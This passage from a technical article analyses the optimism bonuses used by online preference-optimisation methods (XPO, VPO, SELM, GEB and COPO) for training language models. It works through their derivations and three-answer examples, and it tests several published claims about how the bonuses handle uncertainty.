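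β log( π*(token|s) / π_ref(token|s) ) = reward of the token + V*(next state) − V*(s).

Summing over all the tokens of an answer cancels every intermediate V*, since each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the value at the prompt remains:

β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − V*(x).

This is the identity behind DPO, with V*(x) in place of β log Z(x). It holds for every answer, not only on average. The cancellation requires that each token fully determines the next state, which is true when a model appends tokens to its own text. Xie and colleagues believe the DPO objective would need further changes when the next state is partly random.

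The identity suggests a way to estimate the value from any policy. For an answer y, the quantity r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) equals V*(x) if π is the best policy and approximates it otherwise. This estimate is higher when the policy gives y a lower probability. Optimism means preferring policies with a higher estimate, so the loss should include a term that lowers log π(y|x).

An exact formula supports this heuristic. Let e(x, y) be the implicit reward of a policy π minus the true reward, and let ν be any other policy. Then

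J_max − J(π) = β · E_ν[ log π(y|x) − log π*(y|x) ] + E_π[ e(x, y) ] − E_ν[ e(x, y) ].

The bonus lowers the first term by making π give less probability to ν's answers. The other two terms measure how much more π overestimates its own answers than ν's. The DPO loss controls this difference if the data contain pairs with one answer from π and one from ν. XPO sets ν to the reference policy, so it evaluates the bonus on the reference policy's answers and collects pairs with one answer from π and one from the reference policy.

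### The three algorithms

XPO runs as follows:

1. Start with the reference policy and an empty dataset.
2. Draw a prompt. Sample one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
3. Ask the annotator which is better and add the pair to the dataset.
4. Choose the policy that minimises L(π) + α · Σ log π(ỹ|x), where L(π) covers all pairs so far and the sum runs over the reference policy's answers ỹ in those pairs.
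5. Return to step 2. After the last round, keep the best policy from any round.

The change takes one line of code because the DPO loss already uses the log-probability of ỹ. In the two-answer example at β = 0.05, log π(B) is −0.09 for the reference policy and −7.6 for the better one. If both answers in the first pair are B, the DPO loss is the same for both policies, so the bonus makes XPO switch to the better one for any positive α.

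In principle, the optimism bonus makes the loss harder to minimise. For a policy whose log-probabilities come from a linear score, the DPO loss is convex, so gradient descent with suitable step sizes approaches its lowest value. Adding the bonus, which is concave in the same parameters, can create several local minima. Xie and colleagues expect optimisation to become harder as β shrinks. The combined objective is convex when β is at least of the order of the largest reward.

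VPO differs in its sampling and in the place where it evaluates the bonus:

1. Draw a prompt and sample two answers from the current policy.
2. Ask the annotator which is better and add the pair to the dataset.
3. Choose the policy that minimises L(π) + αβ · E_cal[ log π(y|x) ], and return to step 1.

Cen, Mei and colleagues do not specify π_cal in the general method. In their small simulated problems, they set it to the reference policy. In one of their language-model experiments, they take the answers for the bonus from a buffer of pairs that the model has already generated and the annotator has labelled. This makes π_cal a mixture of earlier policies that changes during training, although their theory assumes a fixed π_cal. They interpret XPO and SELM as versions of VPO with other choices of π_cal.

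For offline data, VPO reverses the sign of the bonus. Without new comparisons, nothing will correct an estimated reward that is too high, so it is safer to be pessimistic. The fit minimises ℓ(r) + α · J*(r), and the extra term in the loss becomes −αβ · E_cal[ log π(y|x) ], which raises the probability of answers from π_cal. Cen, Mei and colleagues prove that the resulting policy maximises its value under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well. If π_cal is the reference policy, the term penalises KL(π_ref ‖ π). If π_cal consists of the preferred answers in the dataset, the method becomes DPO plus ordinary fine-tuning on those answers. This resembles DPO-Positive, an earlier remedy for DPO's tendency to lower the probability of preferred answers.

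SELM, as Zhang and colleagues run it, relies on an existing preference dataset that supplies a preferred and a rejected answer for each prompt:

1. Split the dataset into three equal parts, one for each round.
2. For each prompt in the current part, sample one answer from the current model.
3. Have a reward model rank this answer together with the two from the dataset. Keep the best and the worst of the three as the training pair.
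4. Train the model to minimise the DPO loss plus α times the average of log π(y|x) over the answers sampled in step 2.
5. Make the trained model the new reference policy and go on to the next part.

The ranking model in their experiments is PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters. They also tried comparing the new answer only with the dataset's preferred answer and replacing one of the two according to the result, but this worked less well.

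| | XPO | VPO, online | SELM, as run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of a pair | Current policy | Current policy | Best of three: one from the current policy, two from the dataset |
| Second answer of a pair | Reference policy | Current policy | Worst of the same three |
| Answers that the bonus pushes down | Reference policy's answers from all rounds | Answers from π_cal | Current policy's answers from this round |
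| Reference policy between rounds | Fixed | Fixed | Replaced by the newly trained model |
| Coefficient of log π | α | αβ | αβ in the derivation, α in the algorithm |

In the third row, SELM's bonus pushes each new policy away from the previous one, whereas XPO's pushes it away from the starting model. Suppose a model learns an excellent new kind of answer in the first round. XPO's bonus doesn't lower the probability of that kind of answer if the starting model rarely gave it. SELM's bonus does lower it in the second round, because the model from the first round already produces such answers.

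The comparisons counteract this if the new answer ranks first. At the start of a SELM round, the policy equals its reference, all implicit rewards are zero, and the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer with a strength of β/2. The bonus lowers it with a strength of α, so the net push is upward only if α is less than β/2. If the new answer ranks in the middle, it does not appear in the training pair, so the bonus lowers its probability without any opposing push from its own comparison.

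### How large the optimism weight is

The same value of α doesn't mean the same thing in all three methods. Zhang and colleagues average both the loss and the bonus over the dataset, and Xie and colleagues sum both over the rounds, which keeps the same balance between them. In both algorithms, α is therefore the strength of the bonus per pair, and β is the natural unit for it. VPO sums the loss but averages the bonus. Its bonus has a total strength of αβ, or αβ/t per pair after t rounds, so if α is fixed, the bonus has less influence as the data accumulate.

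XPO's theorem sets α proportional to β/√T, where T is the total number of rounds. Omitting β from the loss therefore makes no real difference, because it reappears in α. VPO's theorem sets α proportional to √T, up to logarithmic factors. Multiplying by β and dividing by T gives a bonus strength per pair proportional to β/√T at the end of training, the same dependence on T as in XPO.

The constants differ much more. VPO's α contains a factor of exp(−2C − C/β), where C bounds the size of the reward parameters. For C = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 1 in 163,000, so the theorem's bonus is almost zero unless T is very large. XPO's factor shrinks exponentially with the range of the rewards but contains no such term in 1/β. In practice, developers choose α by trial. Cen, Mei and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.1 in their summarisation experiment, far larger than these constants would give for a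 typical run.

### Where the second answer should come from

Xie and colleagues warn against drawing both answers from the current policy, as online DPO and VPO do. They say the method can then fail to explore adequately at small β, even when the reference policy covers the good answers well. They mention this only in passing, without an accompanying example, but the exact formula above suggests a reason. The bonus is safe only if the data show whether the policy overestimates its own answers relative to the familiar ones, and pairs from a single policy may hardly ever provide that comparison.

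In the example with C, fewer than 1% of pairs compare C with an acceptable answer when both answers come from the mistaken policy, but 98.6% do when the second answer comes from the reference policy. Exposing the mistake may then take one or two labels instead of a hundred or more. The source of the second answer matters more with a bonus, because the bonus steers the policy toward answers whose rewards may be overestimated. It also matters more at small β, where the policy tends to concentrate on a few answers.

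VPO's guarantee shows that a method can learn even when it draws both answers from the current policy. However, its regret bound contains exp(C/β), the kind of factor that XPO avoids. This is consistent with the warning, but an upper bound doesn't prove that VPO's regret is actually that large.

When the second answer comes from a fixed reference policy, the trained model wins nearly every comparison once it is much better than its starting point, and the labels then provide little information about which of its good answers is best. With a reward gap of 5, for example, the better answer wins 99.3% of the time. Xie and colleagues give a general version of XPO that accepts any fixed policy for the second answer and evaluates the bonus on answers from that same policy. Another variant draws the second answer from a random earlier round, so those answers improve as the model does. The bonus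 then lowers the probability of answers from the whole history of training, including recent good ones.

The practical recipes do not always follow the theory on sampling. Xie and colleagues describe the data in their language-model experiment as large batches of pairs from the current policy. Taken literally, this is the sampling scheme they warn against, though the wording may be loose. SELM's practical version does mix sources, since two of its three candidate answers are taken from the dataset, but those answers came from other models, not the reference policy.

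Zhang and colleagues analyse a different version, which, like XPO, samples one answer from the latest policy and one from the reference policy. As printed, that algorithm also replaces the reference policy with the latest policy after every round, so both answers would come from the same model, but their proof treats the reference policy as fixed.

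## Whether the added term favours answers whose reward is uncertain

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form of optimism, which adds a measured uncertainty to each estimated reward. The term in XPO, VPO and SELM includes no such measure. It averages log π over answers from a reference or calibration policy, without counting labels. If two answers have the same probabilities, the term treats them identically, even if one has a thousand labels and the other has none.

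Uncertainty can still affect the result, because the policy must also fit the comparisons. The DPO loss resists changes to a reward difference that many comparisons agree on, but where there are no comparisons, even a very weak bonus can decide the outcome. The comparisons therefore determine which probabilities are free to move, but not the direction in which they move.

### What the term does near the reference policy

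Take π_cal = π_ref, as in XPO and in the derivation of SELM. Training then lowers the average of log π over the reference policy's answers. At the start of training π equals π_ref, and the expected gradient of that average is

E_ref[ ∇ log π(y|x) ] = Σ π_ref(y|x) · ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0.

When the trained policy equals the reference policy, the two cancel in the bonus's average gradient, leaving only the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and on average the bonus doesn't push the policy in any direction. This applies at the start of XPO's first round and at the start of every round of SELM, which resets the reference policy each time.

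The gradient vanishes because KL(π_ref ‖ π), the quantity that the bonus rewards, has its minimum at π = π_ref. Every departure from the reference policy increases it. To see what happens after a small departure, suppose that each answer has its own adjustable score and that the policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. A gradient step on the bonus then changes the score of answer y in proportion to

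α · ( π(y|x) − π_ref(y|x) ).

The bonus pushes an answer's probability further in the direction it has already moved. It therefore amplifies changes caused by something else, such as the comparisons, the network's generalisation from them, or chance.

Chance matters because training uses a finite sample of answers. Suppose the reference policy gives answer C 1% of the time, and the bonus uses 50 sampled answers. There is a 61% chance that C is not among them, in which case lowering the log-probabilities of the sampled answers raises C. If C appears once, it makes up 2% of the sample, twice its true share, and the first step lowers C by as much as it would have raised it if C were absent.

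Zhang and colleagues interpret the gradient differently. They rewrite the average over the reference policy's answers as an average over the current policy's answers, so the bonus contributes

−αβ · E_π[ exp( −r̂(x, y) / β ) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

to each update, where r̂ is the implicit reward. The exponential is large when the implicit reward is low. They conclude that the term makes low-reward answers less likely and steers the model toward answers with a high implicit reward.

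However, exp(−r̂/β) is π_ref/π. An answer that has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability has a weight of 10, but the current policy also gives it a tenth as often as the reference does, so its total influence is still π_ref. Since ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own answers, subtracting 1 from every weight leaves the gradient unchanged. The weight is then 9 for the answer that has fallen tenfold and −0.9 for one that has risen tenfold, which is the same amplification as before. A high implicit reward here means only that an answer has gained probability relative to the reference, which may or may not reflect a label. Zhang and colleagues say their method does not estimate uncertainty explicitly.

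### An example with three answers

Suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Annotators have compared A with B many times and the results are even, but they have never seen C. Fitting the data requires A and B to have equal implicit rewards, so their probabilities must stay in the ratio 70 to 29, while the probability of C can be anything.

The bonus alone has no maximum, but the theorems for XPO and SELM assume a limit on log(π/π_ref). If the limit is 3 in either direction, C can rise by a factor of about 20, to 0.20, or fall by the same factor, to 0.0005. If C has probability c,

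KL(π_ref ‖ π) = 0.99 · log( 0.99 / (1 − c) ) + 0.01 · log( 0.01 / c ).

This is about 0.18 at c = 0.20 and 0.02 at c = 0.0005. An exact optimiser therefore raises C's probability to 0.20. If β is 0.1, this policy's implicit reward for C is 0.32 higher than for A and B.

In this case the term works as its designers intended, and the next round produces much more evidence about C. When each pair has one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy, as in XPO, 21% of pairs compare C with A or B, compared with only 2% without the bonus.

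A gradient method might not reach this optimum. The divergence is zero at c = 0.01 and rises on both sides, so a policy that starts to lower C will keep lowering it unless something else intervenes. Lowering C to 0.005 gives a divergence of 0.0019, whereas raising it by the same amount, to 0.015, gives only 0.0010. Raising C gives the larger divergence only when the change is larger.

In the example, C is both the rarest answer and the only one without comparisons, so the example does not separate uncertainty from rarity. The next table separates them by changing which answer lacks comparisons. In each row, the other two answers have tied, and the limit on log(π/π_ref) is still 3.

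| Answer without comparisons | Probability under π_ref | KL(π_ref ‖ π) if it rises to the limit | KL(π_ref ‖ π) if it falls to the limit | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.02 | Raises C to 0.20 |
| B | 0.29 | 1.78 | 0.64 | Raises B to 0.96 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.66 | 1.75 | Lowers A to 0.03 |

The bonus lowers A when A is the untested answer, whereas a bonus for measured uncertainty would raise whichever answer had no comparisons. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so if nobody has compared A with B or C, the data leave B and C's advantage over A as uncertain as A's advantage over them. The bonus favours whichever side, A or the pair B and C, has less probability under the reference policy.

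This can still be sensible exploration. If the second answer in each pair comes from the reference policy, 69% of the next pairs compare A with B or C, and the labels soon resolve the uncertainty. But if both answers come from the current policy, as in VPO, only 7% of them make that comparison.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how serious this mismatch can become. They interpret VPO's biased fit as searching the reward functions that still fit the data for answers whose reward might greatly exceed the average under the calibration policy, π_cal. In this interpretation, the bonus responds only to uncertainty relative to π_cal, whereas comparing two answers from the current policy mainly reduces the uncertainty between those two.

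Their example also has three answers, equally likely under the reference policy. One has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, and the calibration policy gives the good answer more than half the time. With probability 4/9, the first pair contains only poor answers. The good answer is then the untested one, and the bonus lowers its probability to at most exp(−r_max/β), where r_max is the largest reward the model allows. Later pairs therefore tend to contain only the poor answers and provide no information about the good one. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 4/(9e), or about 16%, VPO has a shortfall of at least ½ for up to ½ · exp(r_max/β) rounds. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 11,000 rounds.

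Drawing the second answer from the reference policy avoids that failure, but Li and Yan construct a different one, in which the reference policy is so poor that two other answers both beat its answers almost every time. The bound they prove for this case is much weaker, with a shortfall of only 0.01 and a probability of 1/64.

If α is fixed, the influence of the bonus also shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and it shrinks faster than the statistical uncertainty. After n roughly even comparisons of two answers, the standard error of their reward gap is about 2/√n. With VPO's weighting, the bonus can shift the fitted gap by at most about 4α/n. For α = 1 and 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.2 and the largest shift is about 0.04. In VPO's theorem, α grows with √T to compensate.

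### When the rare answer is gibberish

The calculation for C does not depend on its text. Whether C is an unusually elegant proof or a string of random words, the comparisons do not determine its reward, the reference policy produces it 1% of the time, and the exact optimum raises that to 20%.

Suppose that C is gibberish with a reward of 0, A and B have rewards of 1, and β = 0.1. The average reward is 0.99 under the reference policy but 0.80 under the optimistic policy, which gives C a probability of 0.20. Each round with the optimistic policy adds about 0.24 to the regret. A single label against C is enough to correct this mistake. The label adds 0.31 more to the DPO loss of the optimistic policy than to that of a policy that gives C a probability of 0.0005. With VPO's weighting and α = 1, the bonus favours the optimistic policy by only 0.016, so it affects the choice between the two only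 when their losses are nearly equal.

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts, nearly all of them gibberish. A label against one of these texts helps with the rest only if the network generalises from it. A trained network probably does generalise well here, and this ability, which does not come from the bonus, is the main reason to expect exploration to stay among readable answers.

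Ordinary DPO also ignores how uncertain its rewards are. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes two answers, one of which has a slightly higher but far more uncertain estimated reward. DPO prefers that answer, although the other is safer when no more data will arrive. During online training, the uncertain answer may be better to try. Both decisions require knowing which estimate is uncertain, and neither the DPO loss nor the bonus provides that information.

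### Whether the bonus curbs DPO's preference for unseen answers

Zhang and colleagues also argue that DPO favours unseen answers indiscriminately, and that SELM's added term reduces this tendency by favouring only the promising ones. They repeat the claim in the abstract of the version they published in 2025 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

Their argument begins with the average implicit reward on the reference policy's answers:

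E_ref[ r̂(x, y) / β ] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This average is zero at the start of training and negative whenever the two policies differ. Zhang and colleagues take this to show that DPO moves probability toward unseen answers. But the identity holds however the policy was trained. Fine-tuning on excellent answers from the reference policy, for example, would also make the average negative. SELM's term rewards a larger KL(π_ref ‖ π), which lowers the average further, so it worsens the problem by Zhang and colleagues' own measure.

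They then offer a theorem about low-reward answers. Take any policy π_ρ with implicit reward r̂_ρ, and find the policy that minimises this reward plus a penalty of β · KL for departing from π_ρ. The theorem states that SELM's term lowers the likelihood of this "lowest-reward" policy's answers. The proof calculates the minimising policy as

π_ρ(y|x) · exp( −r̂_ρ(x, y) / β ) = π_ρ(y|x) · π_ref(y|x) / π_ρ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x).

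The result is the reference policy for any π_ρ. The theorem therefore restates that the term lowers the likelihood of the reference policy's answers. It doesn't show that those answers are bad or that the ones replacing them are good.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that DPO lowers the average log-likelihood of both preferred and rejected answers on a test set, although some individual answers become more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms by experiment that when both probabilities fall, the lost probability goes to answers outside the training distribution. These results support the first half of SELM's claim, that DPO can favour unseen answers.

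The favour may be less indiscriminate than Zhang and colleagues suggest. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one gradient step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and of answers with a similar meaning, lowered that of the rejected answer, and hardly changed that of unrelated answers. On larger datasets, such spillovers between answers may be one reason preferred answers sometimes lose probability.

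The probability that an answer loses may also go to common answers rather than rare ones. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO update can raise the probability of answers outside the pair, particularly those that were already likely. In the three-answer example, lowering A's score alone multiplies the probabilities of B and C by the same factor, so B receives 97% of the probability that A loses and C receives 3%. An answer that is absent from the preference data can still be fairly likely under the model.

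If the problem is that good answers become less likely, SELM's term has the wrong sign. VPO's offline version and DPO-Positive use terms with the opposite sign.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments offer some support for their claim. After one round of training from the Zephyr model, SELM gave higher implicit rewards than DPO to both the preferred and the rejected answers in a held-out set. So SELM either reduced the likelihood of those answers less than DPO did or increased it more. But these answers came from the dataset, not the model, so the result doesn't show which unseen answers either method favoured.

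*Self-Exploring Language Models* also reports a test that sampled three answers per prompt from each model after the second round. SELM's answers had higher implicit rewards for most prompts. If each model scored its own answers, this result mostly reflects distance from the reference policy, because a policy's average implicit reward on its own answers is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). A stronger test would compare the two models' unfamiliar answers using a reward that neither model produced.

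### The claim that the bonuses cancel out

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, make a more basic objection. They argue that the theory behind existing bonuses fails to produce optimism at all. Their Definition 3.1 replaces measured uncertainty with a condition on derivatives. A bonus L_bonus, which training tries to increase, is optimistic if

∂/∂π_s(y|x) [ ∂L_bonus / ∂π(y|x) ] < 0,

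where π_s is the policy that represents how the data arose over all rounds so far. The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus pushes up the probability of an answer. The condition requires this push to be stronger for answers that earlier policies seldom gave. Since π_s is impractical to compute, Li and colleagues use π_ref in its place.

One possible bonus is J*(r), the best attainable value under the reward r, with no calibration or baseline. By Lemma 3.1, adding this bonus leaves the resulting set of policies unchanged, because J*(r) is the average of β log Z(x), and Z is 1 under DPO's implicit reward. The bonus is therefore zero for every policy, and only the ordinary DPO loss remains.

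Lemma 3.2 replaces the KL penalty with other members of the α-divergence family. Each member has an index between 0 and 1, where 1 gives KL(π ‖ π_ref), 0 gives KL(π_ref ‖ π), and ½ gives a version of the Hellinger distance. (This index is unrelated to the optimism weight α, which Li and colleagues write as κ.) When the index is below 1, the push on an answer is proportional to a positive power of π_ref/π, so it grows with π_ref, which is the opposite of what Definition 3.1 requires. With an index of 0, for instance, the bonus becomes E_ref[ log(π/π_ref) ], which raises the likelihood of the reference policy's answers. SELM and XPO use the same expression with the opposite sign.

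Theorem 3.3 extends the result to general f-divergences, which have the form E_ref[ f(π/π_ref) ] for a convex function f. According to the theorem, the bonus drives the policy back to π_ref if u · f″(u) is monotone, where u = π/π_ref. The proof shows that u · f″(u) must have the same value for every answer at a stationary point. If u · f″(u) is strictly monotone, u must then be the same for every answer, so π = π_ref.

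The proof doesn't rule out that the stationary point is a minimum, though. The bonus has its maximum at π_ref if u · f″(u) is decreasing, as it is for the α-divergences with an index below 1, and its minimum there if u · f″(u) is increasing. Li and colleagues list one of the increasing cases, Pearson's χ² divergence with f(u) = (u − 1)², among those their theorem covers. Its bonus is E_ref[u²] − 1, which is zero at π_ref and positive everywhere else, so it drives the policy away from the reference. This bonus even meets Definition 3.1. For ordinary KL, u · f″(u) is constant and every policy is stationary, in agreement with Lemma 3.1.

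Under the KL penalty that XPO, VPO and SELM use, the bonus described in the lemma has no effect. The abstract states that existing bonuses bias exploration toward answers the reference policy already favours, but the lemmas establish this bias only for divergences other than KL.

### Why the objection does not apply to the implemented bonuses

Lemma 3.1 is correct, but it applies only to an uncalibrated bonus, which VPO, SELM and XPO do not optimise. VPO's calibration policy and SELM's baseline both keep the bonus from cancelling, and XPO evaluates log π directly on the reference policy's answers.

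Li and colleagues largely accept this. They describe SELM's subtraction as an adaptation that still leaves a working term, and show that the implemented bonuses of SELM and XPO belong to their own optimistic framework. For L_bonus = −E_ref[ log π ], the derivative with respect to an answer's probability π is −π_ref/π. Differentiating this with respect to π_ref gives −1/π, which is negative as required.

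The framework also includes VPO, but VPO meets the strict condition only if π_cal gives more probability to answers that the sampling policy often produces, as a sensible choice of π_cal would. If π_cal is fixed and independent of π_ref, the push is −π_cal/π, which doesn't change with π_ref, so its derivative with respect to π_ref is zero rather than negative.

The other criticism of VPO is that the rejected answers it uses for calibration in practice do not have an average reward of zero. But subtracting a constant from the rewards gives any fixed π_cal that average. VPO instead departs from the theory because its π_cal changes during training.

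Li and colleagues also argue that these adaptations can't extend beyond KL. SELM's baseline does extend, although the result is no longer a simple log-probability. Subtracting the reference policy's average reward from the best value under an f-divergence penalty gives

β · E_ref[ (u − 1) · f′(u) − f(u) ], where u = π/π_ref.

For a strictly convex f with f(1) = 0, this is zero at π_ref and positive everywhere else. So with the baseline included, the bonus never pulls the policy back to the reference. But it doesn't always satisfy Definition 3.1. With an index of 0, it satisfies it only for answers whose probability has less than doubled.

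### The replacement bonuses and rarity as a measure of uncertainty

The General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) adds a term that depends on π_ref to the reward inside J*, in order to offset the pull of the divergence penalty. After simplification, the bonus is

β · E_ref[ u · f′(u) − f(u) ],

where u is now a function that the designer chooses. If u depends only on π, any strictly decreasing function above a minimum value satisfies Definition 3.1. Under a KL penalty, the expression reduces to the average of u, apart from constants. Choosing u = 1 − log π recovers the bonus of SELM and XPO. Li and colleagues propose three alternatives, which reduce to −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π).

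The three-answer example gives these values for the bonuses. A and B have tied, C is untested, and the factor β is left out.

| Average over π_ref's answers | C at 0.0005 | C at 0.01 (reference) | C at 0.20 | C at the exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log π (SELM, XPO) | 0.675 | 0.655 | 0.836 | 0.20 |
| −π | −0.580 | −0.574 | −0.466 | 0.20 |
| 1/π | 21.98 | 3.00 | 2.53 | 0.0005 |
| arctanh(1 − π) | 0.509 | 0.500 | 0.629 | 0.20 |

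The 1/π bonus suppresses the untested answer. At the reference policy, its push on an answer is −π_ref/π², which equals −1/π_ref, so it pushes the rarest answers down the most. The bonus still satisfies Definition 3.1, because the definition holds π constant and varies π_ref, comparing two answers that have the same probability now but had different probabilities under the reference policy. No such pair exists at the start of training, when π equals π_ref for every answer. Satisfying the definition therefore doesn't guarantee that a bonus favours rare answers, let alone uncertain ones.

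The −π bonus pushes the policy away from common answers from the first step. In the example, its expected gradient at the reference policy lowers A's score and raises those of B and C, whereas the expected gradient of the logarithmic bonus is zero. But for long texts, −π has almost no gradient and 1/π is enormous, because a 300-token answer with an average token probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 10⁻²⁹. Since the raw values differ so much between designs, Li and colleagues recommend choosing the weight κ by the size of the bonus relative to the main loss.

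In practice, they also apply the bonus only to rejected answers, to avoid lowering the probability of preferred ones. They argue that rejected answers lie in regions of low reference probability. If that were true, the restriction would defeat its purpose, because the bonus lowers the probability of the answers it averages over. A more plausible benefit is that the restricted term strengthens the penalty on answers an annotator has already judged worse, which uses information about quality rather than uncertainty.

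Rarity under the reference policy π_ref is a reasonable substitute for uncertainty when the data come from π_ref and each answer must be learned separately. In 100 draws from π_ref, A appears about 70 times, B about 29 times and C about once. With a simple margin of 1/√n, where n is the number of times an answer appears, uncertainty rises from about 0.12 for A to about 0.19 for B and about 1 for C.

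An answer's rarity is a weaker sign that its reward is uncertain when the network can generalise. A familiar answer with an unusual spelling mistake may be extremely rare, but its reward is easy to predict from the version without the mistake. A common kind of answer may still have an uncertain reward if it contains a claim that no annotator has checked.

It also weakens as training proceeds. Suppose XPO keeps C at 20% for 100 rounds. C then makes up about 10% of the 200 sampled answers and is compared with A or B roughly 20 times. But C still has a probability of 1% under the fixed reference policy, so the bonus still treats it as unfamiliar. Replacing the reference policy after each round, as SELM does, corrects this but discards the record of earlier rounds. An answer that received many labels in the first round and then became rare will look unexplored again. Definition 3.1 avoids both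 problems in principle, because π_s covers all the earlier policies, but replacing π_s with π_ref brings them back.

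## Bonuses that estimate uncertainty explicitly

A bonus b(x, y) that estimates uncertainty directly is large where there is little data and shrinks as labels accumulate, unlike one based on an answer's rarity under a fixed policy. Three methods published since 2025 build a direct uncertainty bonus into a DPO-style loss. All three take the bonus from the theory of linear reward models, which has a simple formula for uncertainty.

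### Uncertainty in a linear reward model

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing the answer, and θ holds the unknown weights. A comparison gives information about θ only along the difference between the two answers' features, ψ = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). The following matrix keeps a record of these differences:

Σ = λI + sum of ψψᵀ over all past comparisons,

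where λ is a positive constant that makes Σ invertible. The uncertainty about a feature vector φ, called its elliptical width, is

w(φ) = √( φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ ).

For example, let the two features be an answer's length and its number of worked examples, with λ = 1.

| Comparisons so far | Width for length | Width for examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 pairs that differ by one unit of length | 0.33 | 1.00 |
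| 99 such pairs | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 99 such pairs, and 3 that differ by one example | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 50 pairs in which the longer answer also has one more example | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The same 50, and one in which the shorter answer has one more example | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The labels in the fifth row show how much annotators like length and examples together, but not which of the two they like. Fifty more pairs of the same kind would leave both widths at 0.71, while one pair of the opposite kind would lower them to 0.41.

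With high probability, the estimated reward gap between two answers is within a fixed multiple of the pair's width from the true gap. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version in which the multiple contains the factor 1 / ( σ(S)(1 − σ(S)) ), where S is an upper limit on the length of θ. This factor grows from about 5 at S = 1 to about 150 at S = 5, because a label gives little information when one answer almost always wins.

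### Getting the width into the loss

A bonus computed from past data doesn't change when the policy changes. Adding it to the loss for stored answers therefore has no effect, since its gradient is zero. One solution is to average the bonus over the policy's own answers, which gives the gradient

∇ E_π[ b(x, y) ] = E_π[ ( b(x, y) − b̄ ) · ∇ log π(y|x) ],

where subtracting the average bonus b̄ makes no difference because the answers come from the policy itself. Answers with above-average uncertainty gain probability, and the others lose it.

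In the earlier three-answer example, the margins of 1/√n average 0.15 over the reference policy's answers. Unlike XPO's term, a bonus equal to these margins lowers the score of A, whose margin is only 0.12, and raises the scores of B and C from the first step. By the time C has appeared 20 times, its bonus has dropped from about 1 to 0.22.

The other solution is to subtract the bonus b from the implicit reward inside the DPO loss. Minimizing the loss then makes the implicit reward equal to the estimated reward plus b. With β = 0.1, if one answer's bonus is 0.2 higher than another's, the bonuses multiply the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by 7.4.

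### Counting similar answers

Count-based online preference optimization (COPO) uses the average over the policy's answers. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, minimise

L(π) − α · E_π[ 1 / √( N(x, y) + λ ) ],

where N counts how often the answer has already appeared. They derive this from the elliptical width by giving each answer a feature of its own, which is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others (one-hot features).

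The derivation loses some information because a count does not record which answers annotators compared with each other. Suppose they have compared A with B 100 times and C with D 100 times. Each answer has a count of 100 and therefore a small bonus, but nothing is known about whether A is better than C. With λ = 1, the width for the difference between A and C has dropped only from 1.41 to 1.00, and more of the same comparisons would not lower it below 1.00.

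Since long texts hardly ever repeat, COPO estimates the counts with a coin-flipping network, a technique from reinforcement learning:

1. Take each answer's last hidden state, the list of 4,096 numbers that a frozen language model computes after reading the prompt and answer.
2. Attach 20 random labels to it, each +1 or −1.
3. Train a small network to predict the labels from the hidden state.
4. Use the root mean square of the network's 20 outputs as the bonus.

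If the same state appears m times with fresh labels each time, the best prediction is the average label, whose expected square is 1/m. The bonus is then about 1/√m. Similar states share predictions, so an answer can look familiar even if it has never appeared before. The network has about 132,000 weights, too few to memorise 20 random labels for each of the roughly 20,000 answers in a round, so its counts must refer to broad groups of answers.

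Bai and colleagues also offer a proof that regret is of order √T for linear rewards, but it has a gap. The proof builds Σ from differences between answers and then measures the width of single answers. With one-hot features, the entries of a difference add up to 0 and those of a single answer add up to 1, so comparisons give no information about a constant added to every answer's reward. With d possible answers and the proof's λ = 4, the width therefore never falls below 1/(2√d). The widths then add up to at least T/(2√d), but the proof needs a sum of order √T. Because the added constant is harmless, the regret may still grow as √T, but this proof doesn't establish that.

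The implementation also differs from the theory. Bai and colleagues sample at temperature zero, which gives one deterministic answer per prompt, and appear to evaluate the bonus on these stored answers. If so, the subtraction of b̄ no longer applies, and the bonus raises the probability of every stored answer, most strongly for the unfamiliar ones. SELM's term lowers the probability of the same kind of answer.

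### What the COPO experiments show

Bai and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, using SELM's dataset and ranking model. The table gives length-corrected win rates, in percent, on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with reference answers.

| Setting | DPO, rounds 1 → 3 | SELM, rounds 1 → 3 | COPO, rounds 1 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 20.5 → 22.2 | 20.5 → 24.3 | 26.4 → 26.9 |
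| Llama | 30.9 → 33.2 | 31.1 → 34.7 | 33.7 → 35.5 |
| Llama, 20% of the data | 26.6 → 28.2 | 27.8 → 29.3 | 28.3 → 31.8 |

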